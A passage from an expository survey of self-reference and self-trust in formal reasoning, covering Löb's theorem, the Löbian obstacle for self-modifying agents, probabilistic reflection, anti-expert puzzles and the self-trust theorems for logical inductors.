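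1. Assume that T proves "if T proves A, then A".
2. Suppose that T proves L. Then T also proves the equivalent sentence "if T proves L, then A". It can also prove that it proves L, since checking a proof is a mechanical task. From these two results, T proves A.
3. T can carry out the reasoning in step 2 itself. It therefore proves "if T proves L, then T proves A", and by the assumption in step 1 it proves "if T proves L, then A".
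4. This last sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. T can now prove that it proves L. Together with the result of step 3, this gives a proof of A.

If A is "0 = 1", then "if T proves A, then A" amounts to the claim that T is consistent. A theory that proved its own consistency would therefore also prove that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### How the theorem blocks an agent

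Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a cautious agent that combines a fallback policy unlikely to do harm, such as doing nothing, with a clever but not fully trusted program that suggests improvements. Each suggestion must come with a proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as that of the fallback action. The agent checks the proof and takes the fallback action if it finds a mistake.

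An outsider who believes that T proves only truths can see that this agent will do at least as well as its fallback policy. Now suppose that the suggested action is to build a successor with the same design and the same theory, and that the successor's fallback policy is at least as good as the agent's own. The agent tries to repeat the outsider's argument:

1. The successor's code shows that it will take either its fallback action or some action b that T proves to be at least as good.
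2. If it takes the fallback action, it does exactly as well as its fallback policy.
3. If it takes b, then T proves that b is at least as good as the fallback action.
4. Therefore b is at least as good.
5. In both cases, the successor does at least as well as its fallback policy, so building it is acceptable.

The fourth step relies on the soundness schema, which leads to a problem called the Löbian obstacle. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves that b is at least as good as the fallback, then it is" only if T already proves that b is at least as good as the fallback. The agent does not know which action its successor will take, so it needs this conditional for every possible b. T would then have to prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback, which would make the fallback the worst possible policy.

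The agent could limit its check to the actions its successor will actually take, but it would have to predict them first. Leaving its own code unchanged doesn't avoid the problem either, because in this model that means handing over to an identical successor, and the agent cannot prove that this is acceptable.

Fallenstein and Soares point out a further problem with Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, an earlier design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is better. The machine can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than its fallback, which is to continue running as it is, because it can't prove its own theory consistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the machine could prove anything, so by continuing to run it might by luck approve the best possible policy.

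### Partial escapes

The simplest way around the problem uses a series of theories. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus the soundness schema for T₀, and so on up to T₇. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the claim that whatever T₆ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₅. But after seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way. An agent expected to improve itself indefinitely would have to rely on a weaker theory after each rewrite.

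Fallenstein found an infinite series of theories that prove only truths, in which each theory proves that certain claims are true if the next theory proves them. The agent can therefore keep rewriting itself forever, and its theories never fall below a strength set at the start. The guarantee covers only claims that something holds at every time, where a computer could check any given time, such as "the program never destroys the world". Claims about expected utility can also take this form if later rewards count for less and the total stays finite.

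Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a method of Fallenstein's called parametric polymorphism, in which agent and successor use the same theory. The theory contains an unspecified number, κ. When the successor proves a claim about κ, the agent may infer only the corresponding claim about κ − 1. For example, if the successor proves that nothing will go wrong for κ steps, the agent can conclude that nothing will go wrong for κ − 1 steps. Trust still weakens with each successor, but the theory stays the same because κ never gets a definite value.

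In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver relaxes what the agent needs to prove by adding a notion of assertibility that is weaker than truth. A theory can affirm that all its theorems are assertible without affirming that they are all true, and the agent may act when it can show that an action is assertibly good. Weaver also considers letting the second agent prove theorems but not act, or restricting which parts of its code a program may rewrite. Assertibility allows more delegation than these restrictions do, but it gives the first agent a weaker assurance.

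People trust their future reasoning every day without proving it sound, so the Löbian obstacle may have more to do with agents that act on proofs than with self-trust. But trusting a successor completely leads to a problem that depends little on formal proof.

### The procrastination paradox

In what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox, an agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits it will face the same choice again. It reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or have a sound argument that someone will press it later. It concludes that the button will be pressed in either case, so there is no harm in waiting. At the next step it reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

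If a theory could contain its own soundness schema, an agent using it could turn this reasoning into a formal proof. An agent using ZFC can't, because the proof fails at the same point as the proof that a successor is safe, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as what resolves the paradox in ZFC. A replacement for ZFC has to let the agent approve good successors without letting it put off acting forever.

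The partial escapes do fairly well by this standard. An agent that starts with T₇ can postpone pressing the button at most seven times, because once it reaches T₀ it can no longer prove that a successor will press it. Fallenstein's infinite series avoids the paradox in another way. No agent in the series has to believe its successor's proof that somebody will press the button eventually, because that is not a claim that something holds at every time.

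In the discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one reader objects that the paradox depends on an endless chain of postponements, and that a finite universe or a built-in countdown would get the button pressed. Another doubts that such waiting could happen in real life. The reply is that even with an infinite future, a human sees at once that the way to get the button pressed is to press it, so the formal agent fails to capture some ordinary human reasoning. Discounting the future would also help, because a very late press would be worth almost nothing, but someone who cares about the indefinite survival of civilisation may not want to discount the future so heavily.

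### From truth to probability

A theory cannot prove its own soundness schema, or even define truth for its own language. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski showed that a consistent language that can express arithmetic cannot contain a predicate "true" that works for all its sentences, because one could then construct a liar sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. Logicians usually respond by discussing truth in a separate, richer language or by leaving some sentences neither true nor false. In an extract MIRI published in 2013, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász object that the second approach leaves many useful sentences undefined, not only the paradoxical ones.

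Christiano and his co-authors proposed putting a probability function into the language instead of a truth predicate. Let P assign a probability to every sentence, including sentences that contain the symbol "P". They require P to be coherent, which means that some way of spreading probability over complete, consistent sets of sentences gives each sentence its value. They also require the probabilistic reflection schema, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

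if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

So if P gives rain a probability of 0.7, it gives probability 1 to that value lying between 0.69 and 0.71, and likewise for any narrower margin around 0.7. Unlike van Fraassen's principle, the schema is about present probabilities. An agent that satisfies the schema almost has introspection, but it may be unsure of the exact values of its credences.

Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* shows why the small error matters. Let W be the sentence "You assign this sentence a probability of less than 30 percent". The schema leads to a contradiction unless the agent's credence in W is exactly 30 percent.

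| Credence in W | What the agent is then certain of | What its credence in W must be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Its credence is below 0.3, so W is true | 1 |
| 0.5 | Its credence is above 0.3, so W is false | 0 |
| 0.3 | Its credence is as close to 0.3 as anyone cares to specify | Anything from 0 to 1 |

The agent's only stable credence in W is 0.3. If the agent were certain that its credence was exactly 0.3, it would have to conclude that W was false, and its credence would drop to 0. Under the schema, it can instead assign a 30 percent chance to its credence being below 0.3 by less than any positive rational number. This is possible because the axioms do not rule out infinitesimals.

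### The fixed-point proof

The remaining step is to show that one assignment can satisfy the schema for all sentences at once. Each coherent assignment P has a collection of all the coherent assignments Q that describe it correctly, meaning that each Q gives probability 1 to every true statement of the form "a < P(φ) < b". P satisfies the schema if it belongs to its own collection.

The table illustrates this for the single sentence W. If P gives W a probability below 0.3, every Q in the collection gives it 1, and if P gives it more than 0.3, every Q gives it 0. At exactly 0.3, Q can give it any value. On a graph of Q's value against P's, the line runs along the top, drops vertically at 0.3 and continues along the bottom, so it must cross the diagonal, where the two values are equal.

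Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in a version for infinitely many dimensions, extends this idea to all the sentences together. It guarantees that some P is in its own collection if the space of coherent assignments has the right shape and the collections meet three conditions:

- No collection is empty. One can always interpret the symbol "P" as the assignment P itself, and so describe it correctly.
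- A mixture of two members of a collection is also a member. If both give a statement probability 1, so does any average of them.
- The collections have no missing edges. If a series of assignments P₁, P₂, … approaches P, and correct descriptions of them approach Q, then Q must describe P correctly.

The schema uses strict inequalities because of the last condition. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the assignments approaching P eventually put φ between a and b as well, so their descriptions eventually give probability 1 to the statement that P(φ) lies between a and b. If the schema used "at most" and "at least" instead, P(φ) could be exactly 0.3 while every assignment in the series gave φ slightly less. The descriptions would then never have to include "P(φ) is at least 0.3".

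The theorem proves that a suitable P exists but gives no way to find it. No computer program can compute even a coherent P that gives probability 1 to the axioms of arithmetic, because one could use it to compute a complete and consistent extension of arithmetic, which is known to be impossible. (Logical inductors later offered a computable substitute whose estimates of its own probabilities become more and more accurate.) Yudkowsky also warned that nobody had yet shown how a self-modifying agent could use the result to overcome the Löbian obstacle.

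A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* showed that the schema does not guarantee sensible choices. Let G be a sentence that is true exactly if its own probability is below 0.1, so that P must assign it probability 0.1. An agent can take either a sure $5 or a gamble that pays $10 unless G is true, which is worth $9. Yet the schema permits credences under which the agent is certain that it will take the $5 and thinks that if it did take the gamble, G would probably be true, so the gamble seems worth less than $5. The schema allows this mistake because it does not have to hold conditional on the agent taking the gamble, to which the agent assigns probability 0.

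### Löb's theorem for probabilities

Stuart Armstrong asked whether a version of Löb's theorem would hold with high probability in place of proof. In this version, for any a below 1, a system that proves "if P(A) is at least 1 − a, then A" also proves A. He worked through the usual proof and concluded that any decent reflective theory of probability must violate this version.

Taking A to be "0 = 1" shows why. The premise then means only that P(0 = 1) is below 1 − a, which any reasonable system should be able to prove, since a contradiction has probability zero. But the probabilistic version would then have the system prove that 0 = 1. Under the schema of Christiano and his co-authors, an agent can be certain that its credence in "0 = 1" is below one in a million, whereas an agent that acts on proofs in ZFC cannot even prove that ZFC will never prove "0 = 1".

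The usual proof of Löb's theorem relies on the fact that whenever a theory proves a statement, it also proves that it has done so. But when P(L) is at least 0.9, the schema gives certainty only that P(L) is above 0.9 minus some small margin.

### Outer and inner reflection

An assignment P can satisfy the schema without giving any credence to the general claim that it does. The schema describes P from outside, and MIRI's researchers called it outer reflection. Inner reflection requires P itself to give probability 1 to the claim that the schema holds for all φ, a and b. An agent that is right about its credences in each case may still be unable to rely on the general fact when it plans. This matters for self-trust because a successor may form credences in sentences that the present agent has never considered.

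Some coherent assignments satisfy outer reflection and others satisfy inner reflection, but none satisfy both. Jessica Taylor proved the stronger result that if P is coherent and satisfies outer reflection, it cannot give positive probability to the claim that it is coherent and that the schema holds for it. Call that claim S, and let G be a sentence that is true exactly if P("if S, then G") is below 1.

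1. Suppose that S and G are both true. Since G is true, P("if S, then G") is below 1. By S, P then gives probability 1 to that fact, which is equivalent to G. It must therefore also give probability 1 to "if S, then G", which is a contradiction. So S and G can't both be true, and P gives their conjunction probability 0.
2. "If S, then G" is therefore true only when S is false, apart from cases with no probability. If P(S) is positive, P("if S, then G") is 1 − P(S), which is below 1.
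3. By outer reflection, P gives probability 1 to the statement that P("if S, then G") is below 1. That statement is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1.
4. But then P("if S, then G") is also 1, which contradicts step 2.

Taylor and others had hoped that an agent with a little confidence in its own reflectiveness could repeatedly condition on being reflective and so gain more power to reason about itself. The result rules this out, because conditioning cannot raise a probability from zero. It does not rule out weaker forms of inner reflection, though Christiano thought that even some versions with a fixed margin of error were impossible.

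Fallenstein showed in 2014 that the procrastination paradox also affects agents that use Christiano's logic, and *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a simpler version. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the outputs of programs, including programs that consult it, and it can answer at random when no definite answer would be consistent. Suppose each agent in an endless line must press the button if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that a later agent will press it, and is otherwise free to press it or not.

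If the probability that a given agent or a later one will press the button were below 1, the probability that a later one will press would also be below 1. The given agent would then have to press, which would make the first probability 1, a contradiction. So the oracle must always assign probability 1 to a future press, and every agent is free to wait. The oracle's answers remain consistent even if nobody ever presses the button.

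### Anti-experts

Philosophers reached similar problems by thinking about people who know how their own credences affect the truth. Suppose a reliable device reads a man's mind and turns on a lamp in the next room exactly when his credence that the lamp is on is below 1/2. He is then an anti-expert about the lamp, because it is off when he thinks it is probably on, and on when he thinks it is probably off.

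If he is coherent and certain what his credences are, he cannot accept that he is an anti-expert. Let his credence that the lamp is on be x. If x is below 1/2, he knows this, so he treats "I am an anti-expert about the lamp" as equivalent to "the lamp is on" and must give it credence x. If x is 1/2 or more, he treats it as equivalent to "the lamp is off" and must give it credence 1 − x. He can therefore never be more than 50 percent confident that he is an anti-expert, however good the evidence. Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that people who receive such evidence should change their opinions until it no longer applies to them. This is good advice for someone with a poor record on a subject, but the lamp responds to whatever credence the man adopts.

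Michael Caie's "Rational Probabilistic Incoherence" (2013) concludes that we should give up the probability axioms in such cases. Caie uses sentences that refer to the agent's own credence in them, but the lamp has the same structure. Suppose the man's credences in "on" and "off" are each penalized by the square of their error. If he is coherent, these credences are x and 1 − x. When x is below 1/2, the lamp is on and the total penalty is 2(1 − x)², which is more than 0.5. When x is 1/2 or more, the lamp is off and the total is 2x², which is at least 0.5. But if he has a credence of 0.5 in "on" and 1 in "off", the lamp is off and the total is only 0.25, so these credences, which sum to 1.5, are more accurate than any coherent ones.

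Catrin Campbell-Moore replied in 2015 that this way of judging accuracy would also require people to be wrong about their own credences and to doubt simple logical truths. For example, suppose a second lamp is on exactly when the man is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 and has a credence below 1/2 that this lamp is on. While he is certain of the sum, his penalty for the lamp is at least 0.25. If he lowers his credence in the sum to 0.99, the lamp will be off whatever he thinks about it. He can then have a credence of 0 that it is on, for a total penalty of 0.0001.

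Campbell-Moore's objection seems right, because nobody should doubt arithmetic just to make a lamp's state easier to guess. Huttegger's argument for Reflection also used penalties, but it compared different credences in a proposition whose truth did not depend on them. Caie lets a proposition's truth change with the credence, so his standard measures how good it would be to have a belief rather than how well the evidence supports it.

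Campbell-Moore also developed a different treatment in *How to express self-referential probability*, which adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth. It settles ordinary sentences first, then sentences about their probabilities, then sentences about those, and so on. Some self-referential sentences never get a definite value. For such a sentence, the theory may establish only that the probability is between 0 and 1, inclusive. This resembles van Fraassen's treatment of a forgotten breakfast, where the later opinion covers the whole range. Campbell-Moore's theory avoids the contradiction but gives no guidance on how to bet on the lamp.

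Christiano's schema suggests another answer, which keeps credences precise and coherent at all times but makes introspection slightly imperfect. The man's credence that the lamp is on should be 1/2, and he should be very slightly unsure whether it is above or below 1/2.

### Axioms that clash

*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* looks for basic rules that credences should follow when sentences can refer to their own probabilities. It keeps classical logic and treats probability as a relation between sentences and numbers, which makes self-reference easy to construct. Two appealing rules, factivity and necessitation, then contradict each other. Factivity is the rule that if P(A) = 1, then A is true. Necessitation is the rule that if the theory proves A, it also proves that P(A) = 1.

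Let K be a sentence that is true exactly if P(K) is below 1. If P(K) were 1, then K would be true by Factivity, and P(K) would be below 1. So P(K) must be below 1, which proves K. But then P(K) is 1 by Necessitation, a contradiction. For credences, Factivity is the natural rule to drop, since people can be certain of things that are false. The schema of Christiano and his co-authors also forces P to assign probability 1 to a false sentence. If P(K) were below 1, P would assign probability 1 to that fact and therefore to K, a contradiction. So P(K) is 1, and K is false.

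Giving up Factivity is harder for knowledge, because nobody can know something false. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies Löb's theorem to the standard logics of knowledge and belief. Agents in these logics can draw consequences from what they know, know that they know it, and know every theorem of the logic. If the language also allows self-reference, these conditions are enough to derive Löb's theorem. Adding Factivity, the rule that whatever the agent knows is true, then makes every sentence provable. Many logics of belief have only the weaker rule that the agent never believes a contradiction, but this makes them inconsistent too. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these kinds of logic. The paper proposes two replacements that block the derivation but keep a recognisably human form of knowledge and belief.

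## How logical inductors come to trust their later beliefs (2016–2020)

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer program that learns to trust its own reasoning without a proof that it is sound, much as people mostly do through experience. The program assigns a credence to every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about its own credences, and revises them as it computes. The only requirement on these credences is, roughly, that nobody with limited computing power could make unlimited money by betting against them. The program's trust in its later credences follows from this requirement, up to errors that shrink to zero over time.

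### A far digit of π

Most people, if asked for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, would give each of the ten digits a probability of about 1/10. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that nothing about this digit is random. Its value follows from the definition of π, and someone who doesn't know it lacks computing time rather than observations. This is called logical uncertainty, whereas uncertainty about how a coin has landed is empirical and can't be removed by thinking.

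A person with coherent credences has no logical uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, she must already be as sure of this as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

Mathematicians have sensible credences about questions they have not settled. Before testing a large number N for divisors, they can put the chance that it is prime at about 1/ln N. For a 60-digit number, this is about 0.7 percent. A theory of logical uncertainty has to explain why 0.7 percent is a better credence than 99 percent, and how the credence should change as they test divisors.

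### Prices that nobody can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market that opens every day. For each sentence there is a ticket worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets a price for every ticket and must buy or sell at that price, so a price of 70 cents represents a credence of 0.7. A slow theorem prover, which they call a deductive process, adds to a public list of the sentences it has proved.

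A trader is a program that uses the prices so far to calculate how many tickets to buy or sell each day. It is efficiently computable if the number of steps it needs to calculate its strategy for day n is at most polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³.

Before anyone knows which sentences are true, a trader's tickets are valued under every labelling of the sentences as true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the published list. The trader exploits the market if its net worth never falls below some fixed limit under any of these labellings but can rise without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits, a condition called the logical induction criterion.

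Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one ticket a day. If the prover publishes the sentence on the tenth day, the trader has risked at most $5 and gains 50 cents a day from then on, so it exploits the market. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose tickets on two sentences cost 20 and 30 cents, and the prover has published that at least one of the sentences is true. The pair costs 50 cents and is worth at least $1.

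The limit on losses excludes traders who get rich by taking ever larger risks. A trader might buy 10 tickets and sell them at a profit, then do the same with 100 and 1,000. If its possible losses grow with each batch, it does not exploit the market, even though it has made money every time.

The criterion is a weaker version of the ban on Dutch books. A reasoner can satisfy it and still lose some money to a trader who has computed a digit of π that the reasoner has not. The criterion rules out only reasoning methods that a fast program could keep winning money from forever.

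For the digits of π, this is enough to produce the right credence. Let the nth sentence be "this digit is a 7", about a digit too far out for anyone to compute by day n. If the price were repeatedly 5 cents, a trader could buy one ticket, wait for the prover to settle it, and then buy another. About one ticket in ten would pay $1, so the trader would gain an average of 5 cents per ticket. If the price were repeatedly 20 cents, a trader could profit by selling. The price must therefore tend to 10 cents, assuming no efficient method predicts the digits better than chance.

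### How the algorithm finds the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can produce such prices. Their algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. It lists every pair of a computer program and a polynomial time limit. The list includes every efficiently computable trader.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any trade that could take a copy over its budget.
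3. It combines the copies into a single large trader, the "trading firm". The copy of trader k with a budget of $b has a weight of 2^−(k+b), and only the first n traders take part on day n.
4. It searches for prices at which the firm's trades on day n can gain at most $2^−n, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The firm's total gains are therefore less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would make unlimited gains, and so would the firm, because the firm's other copies can lose at most $2 in total after weighting. Since the firm gains less than $1, no efficiently computable trader exploits these prices.

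The last step looks circular because the firm's trades depend on the prices the algorithm is choosing. If a trader bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or more, it would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require continuous strategies, in which a trader moves gradually from buying to selling as the price changes and does neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which is related to the one behind the earlier probabilistic reflection schema, extends this to all the sentences at once. It guarantees prices at which the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, and neither kind of trade can make a profit. The algorithm then tries one set of fractions after another until it finds prices close enough to these. In slides for a talk in August 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues called the approach "a financial solution to the computer science problem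 of metamathematics".

### What "in a timely manner" means

The theorems about logical inductors concern sequences of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on. A sequence is efficiently computable if a program can write down its nth member in time polynomial in n. The sentences in such a sequence can still be very hard to settle. For example, "This program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" is short, but running the program to check it could take a billion years.

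Let Pₙ stand for the prices on day n. A logical inductor assigns probabilities pₙ to the sentences in a timely manner if the difference between Pₙ(φₙ) and pₙ tends to zero. This is written

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ pₙ

So one checks the price of the first sentence on the first day, the second on the second day, and so on. For any margin, however small, there is a day after which every price checked this way falls within it.

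If every sentence in an efficiently computable sequence is provable, the inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the prover needs far longer than n days to reach that sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could check Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas only slowly. After enough had turned out right, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before he had a proof.

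To compare today's prices with later ones, they use a deferral function f, which assigns a later day f(n) to each day n. Computing f(n) must take time polynomial in f(n), a condition that n + 1, 2n and 2ⁿ all meet. This gives a trader enough time on day f(n) to work out that it is the day assigned to n.

### Knowing its own prices

Since a logical inductor is a computer program, the language of arithmetic contains sentences about its prices. The introspection theorem concerns sentences of the form "on day n, the price of φₙ is between aₙ and bₙ". For any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to zero, there are errors εₙ that also shrink to zero, such that

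- if Pₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ;
- if Pₙ(φₙ) is below aₙ − δₙ or above bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

A logical inductor therefore comes to know its own prices, except when they are extremely close to one of the limits. The probabilistic reflection schema allowed a similar small error, but it required certainty from the start, and no program could satisfy it.

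Two related theorems use expected values. Let X be a number between 0 and 1 that a formula defines, such as the output of a long computation. Its expected value on day n, Eₙ(X), is the average of the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/n" and so on up to "X > (n − 1)/n". On day 4, prices of $1, 80 cents, 40 cents and 20 cents would give an expected value of 0.6. The theorems are

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Pₙ(φₙ)") and Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Eₙ(Xₙ)")

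In words, the inductor's estimates of its own present credences and expected values are correct, up to a vanishing error.

### "My price will be below 80 cents"

A sentence about its own price seems to let traders exploit such a reasoner. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below p", with p set at 80 cents, and suppose a ticket pays $1 if χₙ is true. If the price is 70 cents, χₙ is true and a buyer gains 30 cents. If the price is 90 cents, χₙ is false and a seller gains 90 cents.

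If the price were below 79 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on those days, waiting for the prover to settle each ticket before buying another, and gain at least 21 cents each time. If the price were above 81 cents on infinitely many days, another trader could gain by selling. The same argument works for any margin around 80 cents, so the price must tend to 80 cents. In general, Pₙ(χₙ) tends to p.

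At exactly 80 cents the sentence is false, so selling would be profitable, but a continuous strategy cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling at that price. A trader that buys heavily at 79.99 cents and sells heavily at 80.01 cents must stop trading at some price between the two, and the algorithm finds that price. The true price is so close to 80 cents that efficient traders can't tell which side it is on. To them it looks 80 percent likely to be below and 20 percent likely to be above.

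The man whose lamp responded to his own credence was in the same position, with 50 percent in place of 80.

### From later prices to present ones

Garrabrant and colleagues prove four theorems about later beliefs. The first, Expected Future Expectations, is

Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ("E_f(n)(Xₙ)")

Today's estimate of a quantity equals today's estimate of the later estimate. Applied to a quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false, it gives the second theorem, No Expected Net Update:

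Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("P_f(n)(φₙ)")

This is the expectation form of Reflection for a reasoner that learns by computing. One should expect it to hold because a trader could exploit repeated violations. Suppose a ticket on φₙ costs 40 cents today, while today's expected value of its price on day f(n) is 60 cents. The trader buys the ticket for 40 cents. It also sells, for 60 cents, a promise to pay the ticket's price on day f(n), which it can build from tickets on sentences about that price. On day f(n) it sells the ticket and uses the proceeds to pay what it owes on the promise. It keeps 20 cents whatever the later price is, and if such gaps kept appearing, it could repeat this forever.

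The proof in the paper's appendix does not construct this trader. It runs as follows:

1. Make a new list that has φₙ in position f(n) and a plain falsehood in every unused position. Because f is a deferral function, the new list is efficiently computable.
2. Apply the theorem about knowing one's own prices to this list. On day f(n), the price of φₙ is about equal to that day's expected value of "the price of φₙ on day f(n)".
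3. So on day f(n), the ticket and the promise cost about the same.
4. By an earlier theorem called Preemptive Learning, they must also cost about the same on day n.

Preemptive Learning states that if the price of every φₙ eventually reaches a given level, then its price on day n is already at or above that level, up to a vanishing error. The same holds for combinations of tickets and for falls in price. This step of the proof rules out a predictable price change. The second step requires the later self to know its own credences. Weisberg had to assume this to derive Reflection from conditioning, but it is a theorem for logical inductors.

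No Expected Net Update is still a weak form of trust, since the person who reads evidence backwards satisfies the expectation form for A. The third theorem, No Expected Net Update under Conditionals, deals with her:

Eₙ("Xₙ · w_f(n)") ≈ Eₙ("E_f(n)(Xₙ) · w_f(n)")

Here w is a weight between 0 and 1 that can depend on the later prices, as long as it changes continuously with them. If the weight is 1 when her later credence in A is 0.6 and 0 when it is 0.4, the two sides are 0.2 and 0.3, as they were for her ticket on A and a later credence of 0.6. A logical inductor cannot keep expecting its later self to misread evidence in this way.

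The fourth theorem, Self-Trust, uses a weight w that is above zero only if the later price of φₙ is above pₙ:

Eₙ("1(φₙ) · w") ≳ pₙ · Eₙ("w")

The symbol 1(φₙ) stands for 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false, and ≳ means "at least, up to a vanishing error". Dividing both sides by the expected weight gives the rough meaning:

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

A logical inductor is now at least 95 percent confident of φ on the supposition that it will later be more than 95 percent confident of it, even if it currently thinks φ unlikely. This trust in its later self has the same "at least" form that philosophers later used for Total Trust.

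Self-Trust follows from the same reasoning as the third theorem, which allows one to replace 1(φₙ) on the left side with the later price. The weight is above zero only when the later price is above pₙ, so the later price times the weight is at least pₙ times the weight. But the rough version divides by the expected weight, which is safe only if the expected weight does not shrink to zero. If the inductor becomes practically certain that its later price will be below pₙ, both sides tend to zero, and the theorem does not limit what the inductor believes about φₙ in the case where the later price is above pₙ.

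### Why the threshold has to be gradual

The weight in the Self-Trust theorem rises gradually with the later price. With a threshold of 0.5 and a margin of 0.02, the weight is 0 for prices up to 0.5, 1/2 at 0.51, and 1 at 0.52 and above. The margin can shrink over time but never reaches zero.

The result would be false with a sharp threshold. Let φₙ be the sentence "the price of φₙ on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If the price on that day is 0.5 or more, φₙ is false. The inductor's present credence in φₙ should therefore be practically zero, supposing that its later credence will be at least 0.5, but a sharp version of Self-Trust would require it to be at least 0.5.

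Van Fraassen's Reflection has the same problem. Given a later price of exactly 0.5, it requires a present credence of 0.5, but the correct credence is 0, even though the later self has forgotten nothing and made no mistake. Like Elga's guru, the later self lacks some information. It knows its price only to within a tiny error, while the earlier self is supposing that the price is exactly 0.5.

The gradual weight removes the conflict, because the inductor can defer to a later credence of about 0.5 and still disagree with one of exactly 0.5. The inductor expects its later price to be extremely close to 0.5. With a threshold of 0.49, the weight will in time be 1, and the theorem requires a present credence of at least 0.49, which the inductor's actual credence of about 0.5 satisfies. With a threshold of 0.5, the later price can exceed the threshold by so little that the weight is about zero,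 and the theorem is satisfied trivially.

### Experience in place of proof

Agents that act on proofs could not approve an equally strong successor, because no consistent theory proves its own soundness schema. A logical inductor faces the same limits on proof but doesn't need to overcome them. If its prover works in a consistent theory T, the sentence "no proof in T with fewer than a million symbols leads to a contradiction" is true but can take far too long to check. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor becomes confident of such sentences in a timely manner, even if the symbol limit in the nth sentence grows as fast as any computable function of n.

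The inductor never becomes certain that T is consistent, because T cannot prove its own consistency and prices tend to $1 only for provable sentences. For any given length, it comes to trust that no proof of that length in T reaches a contradiction, but it never fully trusts the general claim. This resembles mathematicians' confidence in arithmetic, which comes partly from long use without a contradiction.

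Logical inductors also provide a version of the calibration that van Fraassen relied on in one of his arguments for Reflection. Among the sentences they give a probability of about 80 percent, the share that are true tends to about 80 percent, if it converges. It may not converge, as Garrabrant and colleagues show with groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences. The sentences in a group are all true if a particular very distant digit of π is even, and all false otherwise, so the reasonable probability for each is 50 percent. But if all the sentences in the group of 1,000 are true, the share of true sentences so far will be far above half, and the next group, ten times larger, may push it just as far below. A good reasoner can therefore look badly calibrated most of the time, at least when its questions are closely linked.

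### The limits of the theorems

All these results describe what happens in the long run, and no program can compute in general how long that is. Suppose a program could compute, for any provable sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of $1. One could then test whether a sentence is provable by searching for a proof while also checking its prices after the computed days. If the sentence is provable, the search finds a proof. If it isn't, its price does not tend to $1, and the checks find a price that is too low. This procedure would decide whether any given sentence is provable, which has been known since the 1930s to be impossible for theories of this strength.

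Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so its early beliefs can be almost anything. One could set every price to zero on day 23, and all the theorems would still hold. The theorems therefore guarantee nothing about any particular day, but the woman who suspects that her drink contains LSQ is unsure about her credences at a particular time, an hour from now. The theorems also apply only to a reasoner whose later prices come from the same unexploitable sequence as its present ones, and she doubts whether her later credences will come from a process that deserves her trust.

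The algorithm is also far too slow to be practical, because it searches blindly for its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues present it as a theoretical model and do not expect anyone to run it. Someone who wants to know about one 60-digit number cannot make the algorithm work on that number first and leave the rest of mathematics for later.

Finally, the theorems are about the beliefs of a logical inductor, which has no goals and makes no choices. The patient who expected to be too frightened to consent to an operation trusted her later credence in the disease, but she could not use Self-Trust to determine whether to leave the decision to her later self. An agent could use a logical inductor's credences to choose between actions, but it would also need credences about what would happen if it took actions it is nearly certain not to take. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how well logical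 inductors answer questions about suppositions that turn out to be impossible.

### Selectively shown proofs

Suppose a reasoner conditions on every theorem she sees, but someone else decides which theorems to show her. In "All Mathematicians are Trollable" (2016), Abram Demski showed that the person choosing the theorems can move her credence in a statement up and down as often as he likes without telling her anything false.

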